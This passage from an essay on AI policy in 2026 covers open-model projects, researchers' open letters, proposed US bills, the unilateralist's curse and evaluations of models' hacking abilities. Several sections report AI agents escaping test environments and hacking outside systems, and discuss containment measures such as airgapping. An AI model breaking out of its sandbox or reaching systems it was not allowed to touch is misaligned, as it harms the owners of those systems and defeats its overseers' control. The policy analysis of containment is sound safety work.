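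Lambert's instinct is that the idea will fail, and he says he hates consortia. Training a model is complicated work in which every part has to fit with the others, and he thinks it goes best when a team pursues its own vision instead of trying to serve every possible user. That is hard with fifty members, who make the fee affordable but will want different things, from a small model for phones to a large one for writing software. They could leave the technical decisions to one laboratory, but then they would have less influence, which is part of what they are paying for.

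He nevertheless expects economic pressure to bring a consortium about. His evidence was that well-known researchers had left Ai2 and Alibaba's Qwen team, that Meta had turned away from its Llama models, and that Moonshot and other Chinese start-ups looked short of money. Nvidia, which gathers partners around its own Nemotron models, is trying something similar with one rich company paying. Lambert gives three reasons why Nvidia might stop:

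- Nemotron could become good enough to compete with Nvidia's largest customers.
- Competition in chips could take away the profits that pay for it.
- Nvidia could decide to keep its chips and build a superintelligence for itself.

So far, companies are still releasing large open-weight models. Meta has returned to releasing weights, and Moonshot and Alibaba have released their largest models yet. But some of the terms are consistent with Lambert's forecast. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) noted that the licences for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from businesses that run the models for customers and pass a $20 million threshold. Moonshot and Meta want the benefits of openness without giving their competitors a free product to sell.

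### The open projects

A few organisations already publish almost everything. The best established is Ai2, a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded in 2014. It is a charity under US tax law, so it has no shareholders. Its OLMo language models are fully open, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that researchers who study what happens inside a model are among OLMo's heaviest users.

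In 2025, Ai2 won $152 million to build open models for science, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia (University of New Mexico, 2025). The first machines began work in May 2026 (Ai2, *Open by design*, 2026). Many of Ai2's models are small. The research agent in Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, released on 1 December 2026 with its code and data, has 4 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Researchers can still use a small model to answer many questions about how training works, and far more laboratories can afford to repeat the experiment.

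The Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang created Marin, which shares its work in progress as well as its results. Outsiders usually see research only when a finished paper comes out, but Marin's team works in public on the code-sharing site GitHub and the chat service Discord. A non-profit funds the work. Marin's latest model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. However, with a tenth of the computation, Snowball's base version beat Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model on the tests the team had used to launch that model.

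Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. According to Feuer, the open software for it is less mature than what the frontier companies use, and very little good data is publicly available. Other new laboratories buy private datasets from brokers and hire large engineering teams to build private software, but an open project cannot publish what it has no right to share.

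Lambert's new non-profit, Trillium Labs, concentrates on post-training. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of outsiders' reach, much as the earlier stage of training had by the start of 2023. He thinks money and commitment can solve this. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists questions that the open literature has neglected, including how developers give a model its personality and how that affects safety and trust. A group without a frontier budget could make progress on some of these questions.

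The Swiss federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Their consortium can train a model that no investor would pay for, and no company can close the project to sell the results. But the consortium has to justify the expense to public funders, who may also lose interest.

These are the beginnings of a commons, but each has its own staff and sets its own priorities. The Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht wants researchers to combine their efforts and build models that do not depend on the large companies. In *The World Is Something We Make* (2026), he credits the field's earlier progress to "frictionless reproducibility", the statistician David Donoho's term for the habit of sharing tasks, code and benchmarks so that anyone can check a result and improve on it. He compares open weights to a program that users can run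 but whose source code they cannot read, and he asks for open data, code and process as well. He knows of only two initiatives committed to this, Marin and Ai2, which he calls "heroic, but vastly under-resourced". Apertus is arguably a third.

Recht thinks that people are plentiful and that open projects can build good datasets, so he sees compute as the main obstacle. He proposes that institutions donate and share idle machines. If this produced one fully open model as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, he expects the community would learn within months to train it for a thousandth of the cost. This is the boldest and least certain claim in the case for openness. Earlier open competitions made training much faster, but they involved far smaller models. Closed companies could also read the results and use them with their own much larger budgets.

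Universities are asking for outside money too. In September 2026 the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and non-profits led by Carnegie Mellon University, called for more investment and collaboration in the United States to speed up work on open models. The Open Source Initiative helped prepare the statement, and its *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed it on the grounds that open models lower costs and give users local control. The statement supports open-weight models as well as fully open ones, so a government could satisfy much of it by helping Meta or Nvidia, without adding anything that Recht would call open.

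### Chips, data and labour

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that openness changes who has power. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, they examine what people need to build and use a model: computing power, data, software frameworks and a great deal of human labour. A few large companies dominate most of these. A developer who downloads a free model may still rent a server from Microsoft, run it on Nvidia's chips and write software with tools that Meta first developed. Widder and colleagues accept that open models can be more transparent and easier to reuse and extend, but deny that this is enough to break up the concentration of power. They also argue that companies use the language of openness to protect their position.

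The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits this description. In the industry's letter defending open weights, which Microsoft (2026) published, the signatories say competition keeps the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, and Nvidia, another signatory, dominates the market for AI chips. Both can gain from free models because customers then have more money for servers and chips. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) makes a similar objection to the debate between the companies that stress openness and those that stress safety.

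Ai2 has the same dependence, since Nvidia supplies just over half of its $152 million award. But depending on a supplier is different from depending on the owner of a closed model. Nvidia could hurt Ai2 by refusing to pay for its next model, but it could not withdraw the OLMo models that scientists already have or secretly alter one in the middle of an experiment. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want many laboratories buying chips, whereas OpenAI has no commercial reason to want more rivals.

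*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) accepts more of the objection and argues that free models will not serve the public unless public institutions also provide the infrastructure to run and maintain them. Apertus is the closest example, though the Swiss state still has to buy its chips. The objection therefore defeats the claim that publishing models is enough, but it is much less damaging to Konwinski's proposal, which includes public investment and shared compute from the start. The objection's point about data and labour is harder to answer, because the open projects have not yet found a public substitute for the expert work that companies buy for post-training.

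### Developers and users

Recht's colleague Shreeharsh Kelkar likes his proposal but fears that it will repeat a disappointment from the history of software. The free software movement of the 1980s wanted people to control their own computers by being free to run, study, change and share the programs on them. The open source movement that followed in 1998 defended the same practice by arguing that it produced better software. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the open source movement succeeded and freed developers, but that ordinary users gained little of the freedom that the free software movement had promised. An Android phone, for example, runs on Linux, whose code anyone may read and change, but few owners could alter how their phone works.

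Kelkar does not think anyone betrayed the movement. People had shared code for different purposes, and the purposes that suited developers and companies prevailed. He sees the same mix of purposes in open AI, whose supporters agree on the means but have not settled whom they want to free. Lambert's Harvard lecture supports his view, since its reasons for wanting open models range from protecting investments to preventing the concentration of power.

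Landay's proposals offer a partial reply. He wants AI that people can run on their own machines, data that they can take with them when they change services, and agents that let them verify who built them and whose interests they serve. None of these requires the user to read code. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. For this task, the farmers don't depend on the large companies, though only because a developer built the tool for them.

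How much Kelkar's objection matters depends on what the commons is for. Scientists are developers in his sense. If open models let them inspect, repeat and extend each other's work, the commons will do what Recht wants, even if most people keep using ChatGPT. But Konwinski defends the commons as a way to protect democracy, and freeing a few thousand researchers from closed models would not achieve that.

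The supporters' aims can also conflict directly. Recht wants all training data to be open. Mozilla reports that a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has built Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The broadcaster wants independence from the large companies as much as Recht does, but achieves it by keeping control of its data. A research commons that accepted only fully open projects would have to exclude it.

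## The case for collective appeals to governments

The argument for appealing to governments is that they already have powers over AI companies that researchers lack, and researchers should tell them how to use those powers. A government can tax a company, inspect it, forbid it to release a model or break it up, and it can pay for computing power that others may use. Researchers will never outspend Google, but they can judge work that few legislators understand.

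Legislators are more likely to listen to researchers who speak together. A single expert may be mistaken or may be seeking a grant. Legislators have less reason to suspect error or self-interest when hundreds of experts from rival institutions agree, though professors who jointly ask for research money still stand to benefit from it.

Bengio made this kind of appeal in April 2026, after Anthropic had decided on its own who could use Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. He told Fortune (2026) that "there needs to be an agency really in charge" of such decisions, and he thought any serious response had to include an agreement with China. The same month he met Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Stuart Russell and other scientists at the Royal Society in London. They signed a statement, described in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), urging countries to act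 together against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that within a year, groups with limited skills might be able to carry out some attacks that only states can manage now. These meetings, held since 2023, let Chinese and Western scientists address both governments at once, which the employees of American companies cannot easily do.

Governments may not act on such appeals. The scientists who built the atomic bomb made two within a year, with very different results.

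### The Franck report and Szilard's petition

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the secret American project to build the atomic bomb, wrote a report for Secretary of War Henry Stimson. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, chaired the group. The Franck report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. It proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to United Nations observers in a desert or on a barren island.

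Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson. Stimson's advisers on atomic policy had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb on Japan without warning. Their own scientific advisers, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, said in mid-June that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, then tried to reach President Truman with a petition. The final version is dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test, and has 70 signatures, including Szilard's. The signatories asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August,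 five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman was abroad and probably never saw it.

The scientists did not all agree, either. Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, polled 150 of them that July. The largest group, 46%, favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15% would have let the armed forces use the bombs however they thought most effective. Even a united laboratory might not have done better, because its scientists could not speak in public or approach Congress, and they had already handed over the work that gave them leverage.

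### The campaign for the McMahon Act

After Hiroshima, the bomb was public knowledge and Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. In October 1945, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have created a part-time commission with wide powers over research, allowed military officers to serve on it, and set long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. May's committee held one day of hearings. When scientists protested, it added a second, at which Szilard testified against the bill.

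This time the scientists organised. They formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere, and in November these joined to form what soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Young physicists such as William Higinbotham, who had worked on electronics at Los Alamos, moved to Washington to explain nuclear physics to members of Congress and talk to journalists. The Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The federation also helped set up a committee through which unions, churches and civic groups passed information to their members, which led voters who were not scientists to write to their senators.

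The scientists' main ally was Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut. He secured a new Senate committee on atomic energy with himself as chair, which kept the subject away from the committees friendliest to the army. The physicist Edward Condon advised him, and the lawyer James Newman helped draft an alternative bill. McMahon introduced the bill in December. It proposed a commission of full-time civilians appointed by the president, and Truman supported it. When Senator Arthur Vandenberg tried to give a military board broad rights to review the commission's work, public protest forced him to accept a weaker version. Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946, and civilians took over from the army at the start of 1947.

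Since the previous summer, the scientists had become famous and free to speak. They now had months instead of weeks, and the government had not yet made its decision. They also had a bill to support, backed by a senator and the president, as well as one to oppose. Civilian control was a smaller request than leaving the bomb unused, since the United States would keep its bombs either way.

The scientists did not get everything they wanted. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke early in 1946, and Congress tightened the bill's rules on secrecy. The final act made almost all information about nuclear weapons "restricted data", secret from the moment anyone produced it, and passing it on with intent to harm the United States could be punished by death. The civilian commission went on building bombs. Many of the scientists cared most about international control of atomic energy, but talks on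 it at the United Nations had reached deadlock by the end of the year.

The secrecy rules are the most worrying part of this history for researchers who want open science. The law that took atomic energy out of the army's control, as the campaigners wanted, also made much of their field secret. The campaigners had an easier opponent than AI researchers have today, because the War Department could lobby but had no shareholders who stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars.

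### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July. According to Scott, employees organised it with support from two AI policy non-profits. The signatories wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI automates its own development.

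The signatories asked for a way to slow or pause AI development, but Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that they did not want anyone to do so now. They did not specify the tools, but an obvious example would be a way for China and the United States to check that the other had stopped a large training run, since neither could safely stop first without one.

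The names were more impressive than the number. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. As a share of staff the signatories were few. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who compared the names with employee numbers on LinkedIn on the day of the launch:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
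|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

LinkedIn's figures are rough, and they include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. More people signed over the next few days, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Still, even at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, about nine in ten employees had not signed by the first evening. Some may have disagreed, and others may not have heard of the appeal in time.

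Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the statement too soft. In comments that Zvi reproduces, he objects to the phrase "emerging risks" because a reader may think of models that break out of a test environment when a signatory may mean machines that replace humanity. Zvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to keep it, because it allowed people who disagree about the danger to sign the same statement.

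The request's ambiguity brought in signatures, but it also lets a government satisfy the request by doing little, such as funding a small research programme on verification. A stronger demand can attract more signatories if they have less to lose. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but most of them did not work at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI.

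John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. The term's technical meaning fits the collective action problem well. A researcher may privately favour a slowdown and suspect that her colleagues do too. Once a thousand of them have said so in public, they all know that the others agree and that everyone else knows it too, which makes it less risky to propose the next step. Amodei's call in September for the companies to slow down together may have been easier to make after July, although he could well have made it anyway.

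The US government has given the signatories little of what they asked for. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that in November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His government seems unlikely to lead an international effort to pace AI. Congress's response was more promising.

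### The scientists' letter of October

Models were still escaping from tests when academics wrote their own appeal. On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories included Bengio, Hinton and well-known computer security specialists such as Dan Boneh of Stanford and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the news site BetaKit that the group had drafted the letter after talking to people in both fields (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Riehl, 2026).

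The signatories made three recommendations. Organisations that develop, test or use models capable of hacking should contain them much more securely and, at first, keep them disconnected from the internet (airgapped). Governments and experts should set up an international body to write standards for safely giving such models more access. Developers should have to report every containment failure to this body, which would eventually publish the reports.

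The scientists wanted developers to keep only one dangerous kind of AI model off the internet by default, and to relax that restriction as the evidence allowed. For example, a company testing whether a new model can break into a bank would build a copy of the bank's systems on machines with no outside connection. If the model found an unexpected way out of the copy, it still couldn't reach any outside systems.

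This request is more precise than the one in *Pacing the Frontier*, and it comes from people with different expertise. AI researchers tend to see an escaped model as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model pursued something its developers did not intend. The October signatories pointed out that one could also see it as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A company can airgap a model without understanding why it behaves as it does. But a model that writes software or searches for security flaws is much less useful offline, and the standard would apply to companies that use such models as well as those that build them.

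The idea of an international body already had some support in government. About two weeks earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a "technology stability board" that would oversee testing, evaluation and release and include a way to report incidents. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly begun questioning the companies by mid-October, so the scientists deserve little credit for the planned investigations, but they did add a standard by which investigators can judge a company's precautions.

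### The industry's letter on open weights

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, a coalition of 25 technology companies and organisations made a quite different appeal to Washington. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reports that the government was weighing new rules for open-weight models, and the coalition asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft organised the appeal, according to Willison. The signatories also asked for more compute for researchers and start-ups and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and tests, both of which academics want.

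The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing at the launch and would gain most from a crackdown. But Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) already listed OpenAI among 32 signatories, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) counted more than 270 by 3 August, including Google. Anthropic published its own position instead. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, but he warned of misuse and of authoritarian governments having more powerful models. He also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation".

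In its letter, the coalition describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way to improve a model, and asks policymakers not to confuse it with theft. OpenAI and Google both signed, although their own terms forbid would-be competitors from distilling their models. They can defend this by pointing to the letter's exception for "unlawful efforts to extract value", but their signatures do not help a university group that wants to distil ChatGPT.

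The letter's effect is also hard to judge. Its main request was that the government refrain from doing something, and a government may refrain for other reasons. The quickest change was among the companies, as two closed-model leaders publicly sided with open weights within days. Compute and datasets would cost the government money, so a budget for them would be better evidence that the letter had helped researchers.

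### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes how they differ:

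| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

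The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted. It goes further, because it would let the government set limits as well as study them. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and employees who think AI may soon automate its own development would consider that very late.

The bills give researchers a text they can ask legislators to support or change, which Szilard lacked in July 1945 and McMahon's supporters had by December. But researchers don't yet have a president who wants to sign it, and one Republican backer for a discussion draft is far from a majority. A campaign like that of 1946 would need scientists to stay in Washington for months, explain the technology in one office after another, and find allies who are not scientists. Most people who signed the July and October letters have so far been asked for little more than a signature.

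### Could the rules protect the leaders?

Scott fears that if the campaign succeeds, a government framework for pacing AI could make the few companies that build frontier models indispensable to "defining the dangers and writing the rules". He thinks the two July letters together point towards a two-tier arrangement in which AI spreads throughout society while a small group owns the most powerful systems.

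Rules can also protect the leaders simply because complying often costs a small developer almost as much as a large one. Suppose approval requires $50 million of testing, security and legal work for each model. This would add 2.5% to the cost of a $2 billion model, but 50% to the cost of a university consortium's $100 million model. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by applying the rules only to models above a capability threshold. A consortium that trained small models would then pay nothing, but one that reached the frontier would still have to pay for compliance.

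A limit on the pace of progress could also freeze the ranking of companies, depending on how legislators write it. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some agreed measure of capability and a challenger's scores 50. If the law lets each company improve by at most 10% a year, and both improve by the maximum, they will reach 110 and 55 after one year, and the challenger will never catch up. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 110 for that year, the leader can still improve by only 10%, but the challenger may go from 50 to 110 as fast as it can. A ceiling would be better for competition, so researchers who support pacing should care a great deal about which kind of limit Congress is considering.

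Open-weight developers have a harder problem because a regulator may want the power to order a model withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous, and published weights can't be withdrawn. Open models could meet the MONITOR Act's approval requirement if the regulator based its decision on tests before release, but only closed models could meet it if the regulator required developers to keep control of their models afterward.

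Supporters of regulation can reply that Congress could combine safety rules with other measures. It could provide public compute so that others can afford to train large models. It could give outside scientists the right to test the companies' models and read their incident reports, so the regulator would depend less on what the companies chose to tell it. It could also leave antitrust enforcement intact, so that companies that met to discuss safety would still face prosecution if they divided up customers.

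The atomic scientists' experience supports part of this reply. The McMahon Act directed the new Atomic Energy Commission to support research by outside institutions. In 1947, nine universities used the commission's money to found Brookhaven National Laboratory, with reactors and accelerators that none of them could afford alone. The government thus gave university physicists access to some of the best machines in the world while keeping weapons research secret.

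Congress may pass only part of a package of safety rules and compute for universities. Safety rules cost the government little, while compute is expensive and needs new money every few years. If legislators passed the rules this year and promised the compute for later, the rules could protect the companies while universities were still waiting for compute. Researchers who want both have good reason to oppose a bill that contains only the rules, as the atomic scientists opposed the May-Johnson bill before they had an alternative.

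### Advocacy that company leaders welcome

Company leaders have supported a surprising amount of regulation. Axios reported that Altman had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and that he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (Zhang, 2026) describes proposals from two other leaders. Amodei wanted an independent agency, like the one that regulates American aviation, that could block the release of a dangerous model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that companies submit models for review 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a legal requirement.

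A company may sincerely want a rule that costs it money, provided its rivals have to obey it too, just as a fishing crew may want a quota for the whole fleet. A company's support for these rules therefore doesn't prove that they are harmless to it. But when employees ask for what their chief executive already wants, they strengthen the company's position rather than check it. The government hears the same request from the company's lobbyists and its scientists, and may mistake them for independent sources.

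A better guide is what the leading companies would lose if the government agreed. They would lose little from *Pacing the Frontier* until someone used the tools. The letter on open weights would expose Google and OpenAI to cheaper competition but benefit Microsoft and Nvidia whoever won. The October letter would force companies to test some of their most profitable models offline and let the public read about their mistakes. It is the clearest attempt of the three to check the companies, and most of its authors work at universities.

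Employees have also made appeals of that kind, in much smaller numbers. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked the companies to stop using agreements that prevented people from criticising them over risks. They wrote that until governments oversaw the companies effectively, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", The Hill reported.

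## The case for leaving frontier AI in few hands

Researchers who publish openly, lobby governments or refuse to work with the companies all assume that the companies need a counterweight. Some people who fear AI think a counterweight would make AI more dangerous, even if everyone involved meant well. They argue that dangerous abilities spread whenever developers publish weights and methods, and that each additional developer might release something recklessly. They also argue that five companies could agree to slow down more easily than fifty if the world needed them to.

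Anyone who downloads a model's published weights gets its abilities, with or without the safeguards. Published methods spread abilities more slowly, since a rival still has to pay for the training. Abilities can also leak from a closed model through its answers. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks, possibly because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and so left Moonshot few such answers to copy. If that is right, keeping a model behind a filtered service limits what leaks.

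### The unilateralist's curse

The worry about additional developers has a mathematical form, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for everyone, but each must estimate whether acting would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, a grazier called Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm.

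Let p be the probability that a developer mistakes a harmful release for a beneficial one, and N the number of developers who could make it. Each judges correctly with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all N judge correctly with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one makes the harmful release is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 5%, P is about 23% for five developers and above 99% for a hundred.

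Independence means that one developer's mistake tells us nothing about whether the next will make it too. This is unrealistic for AI companies, which use similar tests, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Suppose that one dangerous model in twenty has a flaw that the usual tests miss, so that each developer has an 81% chance of misjudging it, and that the chance is only 1% for the other nineteen. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a harmful release grows more slowly with the number of developers:

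| Developers | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | above 99% | 65% |

A hundred frontier AI developers are much more dangerous than five. But limiting their number does little to protect against a flaw that everyone overlooks, because even a single developer would probably release a model with that flaw.

Developers can also correct for the curse. A developer who knows that four others have held back a similar model has good reason to doubt their own optimism. Developers who cannot talk to one another can still demand a wider margin of safety. In one example by Bostrom and colleagues, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of four should act only if it exceeds one standard deviation of their errors. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues more generally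 that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. AI companies may not be so careful, since a company that expects to earn billions from a release has a motive to believe its own estimate.

N should include only developers who could release something more dangerous than what is already available, so Ai2's small models don't increase it. If a research commons joined five companies at the frontier, N would rise from five to six, and the risk in the independent case would rise from 23% to 26%. Publishing the weights of the commons' model would be far riskier, because thousands of people could then modify the model and decide what to do with it.

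### Agreeing to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the world to be able to slow AI down, and each additional developer would make that harder. If every developer has to take part, and each independently agrees with probability 90%, then five will all agree 59% of the time and fifty only 0.5% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one member can block what all the others want. Compliance also becomes harder to check, because five companies that inspect one another form 10 pairs, while fifty form 1,225.

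The agreement would have to include everyone near the frontier, though. An American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without binding Moonshot in Beijing. If each developer follows its own country's law, the country that views a technology most favourably decides for the rest. China has shown some interest in its own restrictions. In October 2026 it proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict AI tools that help find security flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

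A small number of companies could also agree more easily to raise prices or shut out a competitor. Anyone who wants few developers for the sake of safety therefore has to accept a greater risk of a cartel, and should want competition authorities to watch the companies closely.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers had anything similar, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability, in the company's own tests, to find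 complex flaws, turn them into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one.

By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking requests. In October, it offered qualifying security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models with fewer restrictions, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

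This is the best evidence from 2026 for leaving frontier AI in few hands. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have received them on the same day as the defenders trying to fix their own software. If ten companies had owned such a model, any one could have ended the defenders' head start.

It is harder to say how much harm the restriction prevented. The head start lasted about nine weeks, and defenders still had to fix the flaws they found. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a "step up". But in the same tests, the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Attackers can choose targets with poor defences, so this result is only partly reassuring.

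### Attackers and open models

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers were using software that lets an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. Security testers had designed such tools to check defences, but the attackers were combining them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", the agency said (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

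This supports the fear that criminals will use open models, but attackers also buy access to other people's models from resellers. These are presumably mostly closed models, since anyone with the hardware can run an open one. Without knowing how many attackers used each, we cannot tell how many attacks closed weights would have prevented. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI was helping defenders as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief, Richard Horne, said earlier that month that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

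Government tests of Kimi K3 show more directly what an open-weight release can add. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 in July, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven.

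K3 was therefore well behind, and the simulated network had no active defenders. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so ordinary customers would have received less help from those models than the testers did. Anyone who downloads K3 gets a model that can sometimes break into a small, badly defended company network once it has initial access.

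### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its next open-weight model less useful to attackers. It had found that the model became better at hacking as it received more training, and traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general programming tasks. It then gave models recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and measured how often they could build a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

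| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

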